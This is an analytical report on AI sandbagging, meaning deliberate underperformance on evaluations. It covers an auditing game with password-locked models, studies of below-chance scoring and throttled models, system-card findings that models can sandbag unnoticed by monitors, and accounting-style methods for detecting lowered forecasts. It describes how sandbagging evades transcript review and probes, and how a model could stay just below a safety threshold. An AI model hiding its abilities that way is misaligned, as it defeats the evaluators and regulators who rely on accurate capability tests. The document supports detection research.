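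Two of the five models were sandbaggers, which the red team had trained to answer like a much smaller model unless the prompt contained a password. The rules required the password to raise the score by at least 10 points on at least one test, so it proved that the ability was still there. The other three models were benign, but the red team had given two of them odd habits to attract suspicion.

The blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It then got another 80 hours in which it could also train the models. The last two columns give its probability that each model was sandbagging:

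| Model | What it really was | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking challenges only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign, a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

Before it could train the models, the blue team got only Oak right, and it said it was confident that Cedar, a sandbagger, was the only model fit to deploy. With training, it got Cedar and Maple right but switched to the wrong answer on Oak, for a total of two out of five. Random guessing would get 2.5 right on average. The blue team's probabilities of sandbagging are probably exaggerated, because it could win only by giving every sandbagger at least 90% and every benign model at most 50%.

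Reading transcripts didn't work on Cedar, because its mistakes looked just like a small model's honest ones. Prompts meant to draw out hidden ability raised some benign models' scores more than Cedar's. Probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, were more promising. The blue team had trained them to tell honest statements from dishonest ones. The probes gave Cedar clearly elevated scores across many tests, but they also reacted to Baobab's double negatives, and the blue team didn't trust them enough to rely on.

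The most effective method was to train a model on a single correct answer to a question from the test. This restored full performance in both sandbaggers, although the blue team ran out of time to try it on Oak's hacking challenges and the researchers confirmed it only after the game. The training also raised the score of benign Baobab by 10 points on GPQA Diamond, the set of hard science questions. It raised Oak's score on the hacking challenges by about 35 points, far more than the 13-point gap the password had revealed. The training evidently adds some ability as well as uncovering hidden ability.

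Sandbagging is therefore easier to remove than to prove. Removing it may be enough for a safety evaluator, who mainly needs to know what the model can do, and Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this kind of training for now. An accusation of sandbagging requires a lower rate of false alarms, especially if sandbagging is rare. Suppose 1 model in 100 sandbags, and a test catches every sandbagger but also flags 10% of benign models. Of every 11 models it flags, about 10 will be benign.

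Yew was benign but drew the most suspicion. The blue team expected too much from a model of its apparent size, so its ordinary failures looked deliberate. How suspicious a low score seems therefore depends on what evaluators expect. Low expectations might help a sandbagging model look benign, and a model that kept expectations low could then stay under a threshold more easily. The game didn't test this possibility.

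The game also included too few models to provide detection rates. There were ten, including five from a practice round with simpler models, in which the blue team caught one of two sandbaggers and raised no false alarms. The red team trained the underperformance directly into its models, so they best represent models that a developer has rigged to fool evaluators. A model that decides to sandbag through its own reasoning might reveal this in what it writes, or it might adapt to the evaluator's methods.

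### Scoring worse than a guesser

Clinical psychologists use multiple-choice questions to identify patients who fake an impairment. A patient who really can't answer will do about as well as someone guessing. A patient who does much worse than that must know the right answers to avoid them so consistently.

The same reasoning puts a floor under scores on multiple-choice tests. Let pA be the share of questions to which A is the right answer, and qA the share of questions on which the model picks A, and so on for the other options. If the model's choices have nothing to do with the right answers, then

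expected score = pA × qA + pB × qB + pC × qC + …

This is a weighted average of the p's, so it can't be lower than the smallest of them. With ten options that are right equally often, the minimum is 10%. On 500 such questions, a guesser would get about 50 right and would have roughly one chance in a thousand of getting 30 or fewer.

*Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) tested whether three small models would score below chance when told to "deliberately underperform". Each model answered 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects, so chance was 10%. The lowest score among the 12 combinations of model and subject was 15.6%.

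Two of the models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini, mostly ignored the instruction to underperform. The third, Llama-3-8B, followed it by favouring answers in the middle of the list. It picked option E 31.8% of the time and F 26.1%, largely regardless of the question. This pulls a score down towards chance but not below it, because E is sometimes right. On physics questions whose answer was E, Llama scored 32.7 points higher when told to underperform than when told to answer normally.

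Qwen and Phi could score below chance. When Cacioli told them to choose the least likely answer, Qwen's economics score fell to 2.4% and Phi's to 3.0%. The test failed on these small models because telling them to do badly didn't lead them to avoid the right answers. Llama stayed above chance even with the more explicit instruction.

Llama's habit of picking E may be a useful warning sign. In a follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, Cacioli moved the answers to different positions. Llama picked E for 51.2% of questions before the move and 49.9% after it, so it was largely choosing by position rather than content. Its accuracy was 72.1% when the right answer was at E and 4.3% when it was at A. An evaluator could look for this by measuring how evenly a model spreads its answers across the positions, on a scale where 1 is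 perfectly even. Llama's figure fell from 0.972 to 0.681 when it was underperforming.

The evidence for this signal comes from a single model. Llama also gave the same letter before and after the move on only 37.3% of questions, below the 50% Cacioli had set in advance as the threshold for confirmation, so the pattern is clear in the totals but not question by question. Nobody yet knows how often the signal would appear in a model that isn't sandbagging.

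### The right score with the wrong mistakes

Larger models do sometimes fall below the floor. Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, asked two leading models to answer four-option questions at some fraction of their normal ability:

| Requested share of normal ability | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No request | 96.8% | 97.6% |
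| 80% | 98.0% | 96.8% |
| 60% | 98.0% | 91.6% |
| 40% | 22.4% | 12.8% |
| 20% (30% for Gemini) | 1.2% | 1.2% |

A model that knew nothing would get about a quarter of these questions right, so a score of 1.2% is very strong evidence that the models knew the answers. They were following instructions, so the low score isn't evidence of a hidden motive. A score above chance wouldn't have been evidence for or against one either.

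The table also shows that the two models had little control over their scores, which barely changed when they were asked for 60% of their normal performance and collapsed when they were asked for 40%. At least on this test, and with prompting alone, they would have had trouble scoring in the low 60s to stay just under a threshold of 65.

Training gives much finer control over a model's score. Gan and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters on the answers of a weaker related model with 1.7 billion. They could bring the larger model's score within 1.9 points of a chosen target by adjusting the strength of the effect. They then checked whether the larger model also made the same mistakes as the weaker one.

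On multiple-choice questions, the throttled model's mistakes did not resemble the weaker model's. The comparison used only questions that the original model had answered correctly, so that any mistake was new. When the throttled model's overall score matched the weaker model's, 46% of its new mistakes were the same letter, compared with at most 27% for the weaker model. When its score was pushed down further, the figure rose to 97%. Two Llama models also favored one letter, but a different one, so the answer key can't explain the pattern. The throttled model also solved 41% of the hardest third of the questions, while the weaker model solved only 15%, which means that it was missing easier questions that the weaker model got right.

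The mistakes were much more natural when the model had to write a structured software command, which has no answer letter to favour. Even on multiple choice, individual answers looked plausible. Two people sorted 740 transcripts by type of mistake and got nearly identical results for the throttled model and the weaker one. Only a count across many questions distinguished the throttled model.

This complements the auditing game, in which the blue team read Cedar's transcripts closely and found nothing suspicious. Cacioli points out that existing detection methods, including those in the game, didn't look at how answers were spread over positions. Adding this check would take little effort. Nobody knows whether it would have caught Cedar, a larger model that the red team had trained in a different way.

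### What developers report about their own models

Anthropic reported that its monitoring of Claude Mythos 5.1 found no instances of sandbagging, which is reassuring on its face. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic had another of its models grade 1,000 test transcripts for signs of sandbagging, such as refusal and deliberate inaccuracy, according to *Sandbagging*, a secondary summary of the company's method. The 597 biology transcripts came from a version of the model trained to be helpful without the usual refusals. This is a sensible precaution, since a model that declines to discuss pathogens for safety reasons can look less able than it is.

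Still, a grader that reads transcripts can only find sandbagging that shows up in them. Cedar would probably have passed.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, when told to, could also sandbag, or deliberately underperform on evaluations, without monitors noticing. OpenAI stresses that Astra is otherwise less likely than its predecessor to violate safety restrictions, so this is evidence of an ability, not a motive. But if a model can sandbag unnoticed when told to, a monitor's failure to find sandbagging is weaker evidence that there is none.

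Astra's reasoning also mentions that it might be in a test much more often than its predecessor's did. Transformer, a news site, reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator with early access to the model, thought this limited what its tests could show. A model has to recognise a test before it can underperform only when it is being measured, though recognising one isn't itself sandbagging.

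### A model's forecast of its own success

A model can also influence expectations by predicting how well it will do. An evaluator who gives that prediction any weight lets the model help set the standard it is judged by. If models were understating their abilities to lower expectations, their predictions would tend to be lower than their actual results.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chance of success on each of 1,140 Python programming tasks before attempting them. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most tended to give higher estimates for the tasks they were more likely to solve. More capable Claude models were less overconfident than weaker ones, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

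Newer models have the same problem. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, asked three models to predict their success at tasks that involve typing commands into a computer. The predictions were too high by 13 to 41 percentage points. Adding those gaps to the actual success rates gives roughly what each model predicted:

| Model | Easier test: predicted | Easier test: actual | Harder test: predicted | Harder test: actual |
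|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 86% | 73% | 77% | 62% |
| Tmax-9B | 77% | 55% | 56% | 32% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | 42% | 63% | 22% |

On the easier test, the three models' success rates span 31 points, but their predictions span only 9. The weakest model predicted a higher success rate than the middle one did. On one of the harder tasks, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

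In a corporate walk-down, the final forecast is just below the result, so the forecast error is slightly positive. The errors here are large and negative, because the forecasts are far above the results. A model that gives such forecasts raises its own bar. If an evaluator expected Qwen3.5-9B to score 50 on the easier test and averaged that with the model's prediction of 80, the bar would rise to 65. The model's actual score of 42 would then miss it by 23 points instead of 8.

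Asking a model how much effort a task took, rather than how confident it is in its answer, can produce a more accurate self-assessment. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models rate their own answers on 38 kinds of task. Confidence ratings were persistently too high, while effort ratings were less over-optimistic and usually predicted mistakes at least as well.

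A model's forecast may also reflect little about that particular model. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether models could predict their own results on nine evaluations, one of which measured ability in different subjects. When a model saw only a description of that evaluation, its predictions barely correlated with its scores across subjects (0.06). Seeing the exact questions raised the correlation to 0.43, but asking the model about "capable AI agents in general" instead of itself gave nearly the same result, 0.40. The average of other models' actual scores had a correlation of 0.83 with the model's own. An evaluator who wants to know which subjects a new model will do poorly in should look at how similar models did before asking the model itself.

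Blandfort and Pawar also found that models' predictions about themselves tend to be flattering. When high rates of some behaviour would be harmful, models predicted rates for themselves that were 15 percentage points lower than for AI agents in general. Overstating success at coding is flattering, but it is less obvious which answer is flattering for hacking or making pathogens, because a high figure suggests both competence and danger. Overconfidence about Python is therefore a poor guide to what a model would predict about an ability that could trigger a safety threshold.

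### Whether a low bar would change the forecast

These forecasts were too high in settings where a low forecast brought no benefit. Companies are also optimistic about themselves in some settings and try to lower expectations in others, so the more relevant question is whether a model's forecast would fall if the model benefited from being judged by a lower standard.

Barkan and colleagues came closest to this with a game about work contracts. They offered each model nine programming tasks, one at a time, which it could accept or decline. A success earned $1 and a failure lost $1. They chose tasks so that the model could do about half of them, so accepting everything would earn nothing on average. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had learned to accept only about half, but its stated chances of success fell much less than its acceptance rate. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts or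 its decisions. All the models kept predicting success more than half the time, despite a record of failure on half the tasks.

A model's earnings depended on which tasks it accepted and whether it succeeded at them, so it had nothing to gain by understating its chances. The game tests whether experience corrects overconfidence, but not whether a model would lower a forecast in order to beat it.

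To find out, researchers could pay for beating the forecast:

payment = score − forecast

Each point off the forecast is then worth a point, and the most profitable forecast is zero. A comparison group would face the same tasks but lose money for any inaccuracy:

payment = −(score − forecast)²

Here a model does best by forecasting the score it expects. If forecasts were lower in the first group than in the second, the difference would measure how much the models had influenced the standard they were judged by. None of the self-prediction studies above made this comparison.

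The comparison group matters because overconfidence could hide the effect. Suppose a model scores 60 on a test. It normally predicts a score of 80, but predicts 70 when it would benefit from a low bar. The prediction has dropped by 10 points but is still too high, so someone who checked only its accuracy would conclude that the model had become better at judging itself.

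## How to detect a bar that has been lowered

Researchers can give an AI model an incentive to forecast low and observe what it does. They can't run that experiment on a listed company, so accounting researchers search forecasts and results for signs that someone has lowered the bar. Some of their methods need only published numbers, while others need a company's private ones. All of them could work on AI developers, given the right records.

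### Too many narrow passes

If nobody interferes, narrow misses should be about as common as narrow passes. A company about to miss analysts' forecast by one cent a share can often avoid it by finding an extra cent of earnings or getting analysts to lower the forecast by a cent, but a company about to miss by fifty cents usually can't. Interference should therefore leave too few results just below the bar and too many at or just above it.

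Burgstahler and Dichev (1997), in *Earnings management to avoid earnings decreases and losses*, found this pattern at two bars, zero profit and the previous year's profit. Small losses and small decreases were unusually rare, and small profits and small increases were unusually common. Their test sorts results into intervals of equal width and compares each interval with its neighbours:

test statistic = (number in the interval − average of the two neighbouring intervals) ÷ standard deviation of that difference

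Suppose 60 of 1,000 results fall in the interval just below the bar, 80 in the interval below that, and 120 in the interval just above the bar. The two neighbouring intervals average 100, so 40 results seem to be missing. The standard deviation of that difference is about 10, which makes the statistic about −4. Chance would very rarely produce a gap that large.

*Earnings Management to Exceed Thresholds* (Degeorge, Patel and Zeckhauser, 1999) applied a similar test to analysts' forecasts, using quarterly results from 5,387 companies between 1974 and 1996. The test statistic was 5.63 at the forecast and no more than 2 at any neighbouring point. The median result matched the forecast, but the mean was 5.43 cents a share below it, because companies that missed sometimes missed by a lot. Someone who looked only at the average error would have concluded only that forecasts were too high.

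Degeorge and colleagues also simulated executives who can't predict their earnings exactly. These executives aim slightly above the bar to be safe, so the excess can appear a little way above it.

An AI version could begin with a simple count. Suppose a researcher finds 40 test results that landed within 2 points of what outsiders had forecast, with 29 above the forecast and 11 below. If the results are independent and both sides are equally likely, the probability of 29 or more narrow passes is

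(C(40, 29) + C(40, 30) + … + C(40, 40)) ÷ 2⁴⁰ ≈ 0.0032

Here C(40, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 40 results pass. The probability is about 0.3%, so luck is a poor explanation.

The answer depends heavily on the assumption that both sides are equally likely. If AI is improving faster than forecasters expect, perhaps 60% of close results would land above the forecast without any interference, and the probability of 29 or more rises to about 7%. To check this, the researcher can compare the number of results 2 to 4 points above the forecast with the number 2 to 4 points below it. If the ratio is similar to the one among close results, the forecasters were probably too pessimistic, but an excess that appears only close to the forecast is more suspicious.

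A pass rate of 29 in 40 would be normal in finance. According to Chicago Booth's *How to Listen for the Hidden Data in Earnings Calls*, an average of 72% of the large American companies in the S&P 500 index beat analysts' estimates each quarter over a five-year period. That figure includes both large and narrow beats.

A low score on a dangerous-capability test suits the developer, so a researcher would look for too many scores just below the threshold. This works only if the threshold is a number, because it is hard to say how close a model came to matching a description.

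### How scaling and selection can create a gap

Durtschi and Easton (2005), in *Earnings Management?*, argue that a gap below the bar isn't by itself evidence of interference, because it can also come from how researchers scale their data, which companies they include, or other differences between the companies on either side of the bar.

Many researchers divide earnings per share by the share price to make companies comparable, but this can create a false spike exactly at the bar. The problem arises because companies report earnings per share in whole cents. An error of one cent becomes 0.2% for a $5 share and 0.02% for a $50 share, but an error of zero stays at zero whatever the price. Dividing therefore spreads out the one-cent errors and leaves the zeros together. Degeorge and colleagues had warned about this and worked in cents to avoid it.

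AI test scores have a similar problem. On a test with 50 questions, scores move in steps of 2 percentage points, so an interval 1 point wide contains either all the results at one score or no results.

Selection is harder to fix. Say a database includes 90% of companies with small profits but only 60% of those with small losses. If there are 100 of each, the database will show 90 small profits and 60 small losses. An AI developer can create a more extreme imbalance by choosing which models to release. If it trains ten models and releases only the five that would beat outsiders' forecasts, every published result is a pass, although nobody has changed a forecast or a score. Anyone studying AI releases would therefore need data on the models that developers shelved.

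Burgstahler and Chuk (2015), in *Do scaling and selection explain earnings discontinuities?*, reply that Durtschi and Easton missed the gap because their tests were too weak to find it. Durtschi and Easton used intervals of the same width for companies of all sizes. But the median market value was $7.5 million in the smallest quarter of companies and $1,983 million in the largest, so an adjustment that would be huge for one company is trivial for another. When Burgstahler and Chuk matched the intervals to company size, they found the gap in unscaled earnings. It was significant in every quarter except the smallest, where the evidence was inconclusive.

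They also cite research in which the gap at zero profit disappeared after the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, a 2002 American law that tightened financial reporting. Researchers scaled and selected their data the same way before and after 2002, so those choices can't easily explain why the gap disappeared. A newer test by Degiannakis and co-authors also supports the original interpretation, even in smaller samples.

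This is a fairly convincing defence of the gap at zero profit, but companies can't lower zero, so those that cluster just above it must have changed their results. The evidence is weaker for analysts' forecasts, which companies can lower. In *An improved test for earnings management using kernel density estimation*, Lahr (2014) points out that earlier tests depend on a bin width that the researcher chooses. Lahr instead used the data to set the amount of smoothing. Among American companies from 1976 to 2010, Lahr found jumps in the distributions of earnings and changes in earnings, but none in the distribution of forecast errors after allowing for rounding.

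A company can beat a forecast by a cent after raising its earnings or after lowering the forecast, so even a real jump at the forecast wouldn't show which it did. Burgstahler and Chuk add that a gap shows some companies acted but doesn't identify them. AI researchers have an advantage because they can often rerun a test. If the excess of narrow passes disappears when outsiders measure the scores, the developers had probably inflated their results. If it remains, it is worth checking whether the forecasts were lowered.

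### Forecasts that switch from too high to too low

A researcher can detect a lowered bar by comparing forecasts of the same result made at different times. Richardson and colleagues did this by counting cases where the forecasts started above the actual result and ended below it.

Forecasts can fall for innocent reasons, so it helps to compare groups of companies. Cheong and Thomas (2014), in *Management of actual and forecast EPS*, did this with 184,227 quarterly results from 1993 to 2011, which they sorted into ten groups by share price. The table gives median growth in earnings per share compared with the same quarter a year earlier, in cents:

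| | Lowest-priced shares | Highest-priced shares |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast nine months before the quarter ended | +5 | +5 |
| Final forecast | +3 | −1 |
| Actual growth | +3 | +1 |

Analysts began with the same expectation for both groups, which was too high. If they had only been learning from the news, their forecasts should have fallen to about the right level. This happened for the low-priced shares, but forecasts for the high-priced shares fell 2 cents too far. Cheong and Thomas conclude that managers probably contributed to the difference, though an average walk-down can happen without them.

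The paper doesn't explain why managers of companies with expensive shares would guide analysts' forecasts down further. A company can halve its share price by splitting each share in two, which changes nothing about its business, so it would be odd if the price itself affected how far managers lower forecasts. Companies with expensive shares may differ in some other way that the comparison misses.

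When a company in the highest-priced group beat its forecast by one cent, its share price tended to fall, apparently because investors had expected it to beat the forecast by two.

To apply this method to AI, researchers would need the same people to repeatedly forecast one model's score on one test under fixed conditions. Epoch AI's comparison, described earlier, recorded its participants' forecasts for 2025 only once. A changing panel can create a false walk-down. If three people forecast 60, 70 and 80 and the most optimistic one drops out, the median falls from 70 to 65 even though nobody has changed their forecast.

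### Predicting what the forecast should have been

Another way to allow for ordinary news is to estimate what analysts would have forecast without guidance. Matsumoto does this in *Management's Incentives to Avoid Negative Earnings Surprises* (2002). The estimate starts with the company's earnings in the same quarter of the previous year. It then adds the growth one would expect from the company's recent earnings and share returns, based on how these were related in the same industry a year earlier. The quantity of interest is

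unexpected forecast = analysts' final forecast − predicted forecast

A negative unexpected forecast suggests that someone persuaded the analysts to lower their forecast. Suppose a company earned $1.00 a share a year ago and the model predicts growth of 8 cents, to $1.08. The analysts' final forecast is $1.03, and the company then earns $1.05. It has beaten the analysts' forecast by 2 cents but fallen 3 cents short of the model's prediction. The unexpected forecast is −5 cents because the analysts' forecast was 5 cents below the prediction.

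Matsumoto found that companies were more likely to avoid missing earnings forecasts when institutions that trade frequently owned more of their shares. The companies seemed to do this both by raising earnings and by guiding forecasts down. Jensen lists the study among several that link the walk-down to managers' guidance.

This method depends on the accuracy of its prediction. If a company loses a large customer and the model doesn't account for the loss, a sensible cut to analysts' forecasts will look like a response to guidance. An honest warning from the company about the lost customer will look like an attempt to lower the bar.

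For AI, the prediction could come from a trend in models' abilities, which outsiders measure on the same tests. Suppose the trend predicts a score of 70 for the next model and outsiders' final forecast is 65. If the trend is typically wrong by 4 points, that error could easily explain a gap of 5 on a single release. Over 16 releases with independent errors, the average error would typically be 4 ÷ √16 = 1 point, so it would be hard to explain an average gap of 5 that way.

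AI progress also speeds up and slows down, which makes the errors less independent. If progress accelerates, a trend fitted to earlier models will be too low for several releases in a row. Forecasts that someone has persuaded forecasters to lower could then match the trend and look normal.

### Whether the pattern grows with the reward

If lowering the bar is deliberate, it should be more common when the company has more to gain from it. Researchers can test this by comparing the same company at different times, or by comparing evaluators who have different reasons to please it.

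Feng and McVay (2010) did both in *Analysts' Incentives to Overweight Management Guidance When Revising Their Short-Term Earnings Forecasts*. They examined 4,985 cases from 1994 to 2005 in which analysts revised their forecasts after a company gave guidance. Analysts at banks that hope to manage a company's share sale have a reason to please its managers. When a company was within a year of announcing a share offering, analysts incorporated 27% more of its guidance into their forecasts, which means a higher w in the earlier formula for the bar.

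The extra weight that analysts gave to guidance before an offering increased their forecast errors by 40% on average. If that guidance were simply more informative, their forecasts should have become more accurate. Feng and McVay also compared analysts who had received the same guidance. Those whose employers could win the business gave it more weight than independent analysts did, and those whose banks later won the business gave it more weight than those whose banks didn't.

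This is strong evidence that evaluators defer more to a company when they have something to gain by doing so. It is weaker evidence of what companies do, because analysts followed guidance upwards as well as downwards. Companies also choose when to sell shares, and Feng and McVay acknowledge that they can't completely rule out that something else about those periods was the cause.

An AI version would need a calendar of what each developer stood to gain and when, including funding rounds, share sales, product launches and decisions about safeguards. It should also predict whether the developer would raise or lower expectations before each date. A developer that is about to raise money has a reason to raise expectations for its next model, while one that is about to report revenue has a reason to lower expectations for the figure. If statements shift in both directions as predicted, general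 pessimism can't explain the pattern.

Researchers could also compare AI evaluators who depend on a developer for early access to its models with those who don't, as in the comparison between analysts. If the dependent evaluators lower their expectations more than the others after the same statement, and end up less accurate, access is probably affecting their judgement.

### When analysts' words and numbers disagree

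An analyst who writes "we expect the company to beat our forecast" expects higher earnings than the forecast states. *Do Analysts Say Anything About Earnings Without Revising Their Earnings Forecasts?* (Berger, Ham and Kaplan, 2019) looked for such disagreements between an analyst's earnings forecast for the current quarter and everything else the analyst published. It found that written comments, changes to share-price targets and changes to forecasts for later quarters all helped to predict the error in the current forecast. None of them should have helped if the current forecast had contained all the analyst's information.

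A summary by Washington University in St. Louis, where two of the researchers worked, gives figures from 8,860 analysts and 7,933 companies over 71 quarters:

| | Chance of an upward revision | Chance of a downward revision |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings forecast for the current quarter | 13% | 19.5% |
| Share-price targets and forecasts for later periods | 11.2% | 9.3% |

Analysts were more likely to cut than raise the forecast a company was about to report against, but slightly more likely to raise than cut their other estimates. In a separate analysis of brokerages' reports, written predictions that a company would beat its forecast outnumbered predictions of a miss by roughly 30%.

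Berger and colleagues think analysts withhold good news from their forecasts to satisfy two audiences. Managers want a forecast they can beat, and paying clients want the good news, which they can find in the full report. People who see only the forecast in a public database get a skewed picture. A search for falling forecasts would not detect this, because an analyst who withholds good news leaves the forecast unchanged.

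However, the analysts themselves chose what to leave out, and nobody can tell from the numbers whether a manager asked them to. Some analysts may also not bother to update a forecast for minor news. That would explain some missing revisions, but not why analysts leave out good news more often than bad.

AI evaluators also publish comments alongside their numbers. A tester might report that a model scored 60 and add, several pages later, that better prompting would probably raise the score. A forecaster might predict 65 and write that 70 wouldn't be surprising. To check forecasts against such comments, researchers would need to collect the full text of reports written before the result and have people who don't know the result classify the comments as optimistic or pessimistic. If optimistic comments regularly come before scores above the forecast, the forecasts have been leaving out information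 that the comments contain.

### Comparing public statements with internal records

The most direct method is to compare what a company says in public with what it says in private. *How and Why Do Managers Use Public Forecasts to Guide the Market?* (Charoenwong, Kimura and Kwan, 2020) makes this comparison in Japan, where stock exchanges require listed companies to forecast their sales and profits. The Ministry of Finance asks many of these companies for the same forecasts in a confidential survey, and the ministry can't penalise them for their answers. The study covers about 1,800 companies a year.

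Charoenwong and colleagues compared public and confidential profit forecasts from the same company in the same year, so a manager's natural optimism would affect both. The public forecasts were lower by about 0.1% of sales, or ¥10 million for a company with sales of ¥10 billion. An unusual number of profits came in just above the public forecasts, but there was no such excess just above the confidential ones. Both sets of forecasts were compared with the same profits, which avoids much of the dispute over which companies to include and how to scale their earnings.

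The pattern also depended on what companies wanted. Public forecasts were lower relative to confidential ones when bonuses made up more of executives' pay. When a company named financing as its main concern, its public profit forecasts were instead higher than its confidential ones, by nearly 0.6% of sales. A company that may soon need to sell shares benefits from a high share price now, even if a higher forecast is harder to beat later. Careless answers to a government survey would not explain this reversal.

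However, both kinds of forecast tended to be too high, and the public ones were more accurate. By the accuracy check used earlier for C3 AI, these companies improved the bar by lowering it. Charoenwong and colleagues suspect that managers made the public forecasts come true. Their evidence is that companies with more pessimistic public forecasts also cut investment below their plans and seemed to adjust their accounts more. Alternatively, managers may take more care over a number that investors will see.

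Internal records come closest to revealing intent, as the emails in the AT&T case did, but they still need interpretation. A high internal number may be a target meant to motivate staff, and the two forecasts may date from different weeks. Researchers also rarely see such records.

For AI developers, the useful records would be dated test scores, internal forecasts and drafts of public statements. These could reveal more than a company's earnings forecasts, because a developer has often tested a model before talking about it. If a developer records a score of 68 on Monday and tells people on Tuesday to expect 60, it can't blame the difference on uncertainty about the future. It might still have a good explanation, such as a plan to release a smaller and cheaper version, so the comparison is valid only if the score and the statement refer to the same version of the model.

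### A study of AI releases

Nobody appears to have combined these methods to study AI developers. A study could do so with four kinds of record:

- Dated forecasts by outsiders. A fixed panel of, say, 200 people would predict each developer's next major model every month, on named tests with a set number of attempts.
- Everything the developer says about the model before release, including boasts and statements that seem neutral. Readers who don't know the results would judge whether each statement points up or down.
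- An independent capability trend, which outsiders would fit to earlier models' scores before each release.
- Final results from an outside laboratory, using the same version of the test that the panel had forecast.

The panel also makes an experiment possible. When a developer makes a statement, the researchers would quickly ask everyone for a new forecast, but show the statement to a random half of the panel first. Anything else in the news should affect both halves equally. The difference between them is then the effect of the statement:

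effect of the statement = average forecast with it − average forecast without it

If individual forecasts have a standard deviation of 10 points and there are 100 people in each half, the standard error of this difference is 10 × √(2 ÷ 100), or about 1.4 points. An effect of −5 points would be clear from a single release. If the statement contained a number, the researchers could also use the formula for the bar to estimate w, the weight the panel gave that number.

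Some panel members will already have seen the statement on social media, which would make its effect look smaller than it is. The researchers should ask members whether they have seen it, and act quickly.

### What would count as a walk-down

A release would count as a walk-down by the developer if it met four conditions, which the researchers should publish before they see any results. The panel's early forecast is above the final result. Its last forecast is below the result. That last forecast is also below the capability trend. Finally, the developer's statements account for a clear part of the fall. Here are three imaginary releases that all score 68:

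| | Release A | Release B | Release C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early forecast | 74 | 74 | 74 |
| Capability trend | 69 | 69 | 69 |
| Last forecast, statement hidden | 70 | 70 | 65 |
| Last forecast, statement shown | 65 | 69 | 65 |
| Effect of the statement | −5 | −1 | 0 |

Release A is a walk-down. Without the statement, the panel's forecast would have been 2 points too high, and with it the forecast was 3 points too low. In release B, the statement lowered expectations but left them closer to the actual result, as an honest correction would. In release C, the forecast also went from too high to too low, but the statement had no effect. Perhaps a rival's disappointing model had lowered everyone's expectations. A study that recorded only the early forecast, the last forecast and the result would classify releases A and C the same way.

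Release A shows that the developer could move the bar and that the bar moved, but not that the developer meant to make its result look better, because an honest but overcautious statement could have the same effect. To study intent, the researchers would check whether walk-downs are more common when developers have more to gain. They would also count the reverse pattern, in which a developer's statements turn a forecast that was too low into one that is too high, since honest mistakes should produce some of both patterns. Internal records would help most, if a developer or an evaluator with inside access provided them.

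### Why the study could miss real bar-shaping

The experiment can measure the effect of one statement quite precisely, but a claim about how developers usually behave needs many releases. Suppose bar-shaping raises the share of results that narrowly pass from 50% to 70%. The table gives the chance of detecting this at the usual 5% level, for different numbers of independent results close to the bar:

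| Close results | Passes needed | Chance of detecting a true pass rate of 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 | 26% |
| 20 | 15 | 42% |
| 40 | 26 | 81% |

One developer may take years to produce 40 major releases, and not all of them will land close to the forecast. Using several tests per release helps less than it seems, because a model that does unexpectedly well on one test tends to do well on others. With m tests per release and a correlation of ρ between their forecast errors, the results are worth only

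number of results ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. Eight releases with five tests each give 40 results. If ρ is 0.6, these are worth about 40 ÷ 3.4, or 12. Combining developers gives a larger sample, but one company's caution can then cancel out another's hype.

A test that was hard when the panel made its first forecast may be nearly solved by the time the model arrives. If the panel expects a score of 97 out of 100, the model can beat the forecast by at most 3 points but can fall short of it by far more. Replacing the test partway through breaks the series of forecasts. The researchers could run several tests of different difficulty from the start, though this would give the panel more work.

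A harder problem is that most people who judge AI never write down what they expect. A regulator who is relieved by a model's score, or a safety team that stops testing because the score seems about right, had an expectation but left no dated record of it. The panel's forecasts are a substitute, but keen forecasters may respond to a developer's statements quite differently from regulators and safety teams. It would help to ask some regulators and testers to record a forecast privately before they see the results.

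Even this wouldn't catch guidance that a developer gives only in private. If the developer tells a testing organisation over the phone to expect a weak model, the panel has no statement to react to, and the study would find no effect. But if the private forecasts showed that testers who spoke to the developer expected 60 while the panel expected 70, the researchers would know whose conversations to ask about.

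## Ways to set a bar the evaluated party cannot move

A developer has much less room to lower its bar if someone else sets it before testing starts. Medical researchers do something similar when they register a trial. Before they have any results, they publish the outcome they will use to judge the treatment. An AI evaluator could register the test version, number of attempts, amount of elicitation and pass mark.

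*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared large American trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their trials, only 2 (8%) did. Registration probably explains part of this fall, but ordinary care had also improved, which makes a new treatment's benefit harder to show.

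Someone also has to compare the plan with the published results. *COMPare* (Goldacre and colleagues, 2019) did this for 67 trials in five leading medical journals and found that 58 had reporting problems serious enough to need a letter of correction.

Publishing a danger threshold in advance could help a model stay just below it. The evaluator can instead publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the document that states the threshold. The hash doesn't reveal the threshold, but it will no longer match if anyone edits the document. The document should also contain a long random string, because otherwise anyone could calculate the hash for every threshold from 0 to 100 and see which one matches.

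Forecasts need a date as well as an independent author. In the worked example from the start, the model beat the lowered forecast by 3 points but missed the original by 2. An older forecast isn't always fairer, since C3 AI's analysts had good reasons to abandon their February figure. Reporting both takes little work and stops a company from presenting a lowered forecast as the only one.

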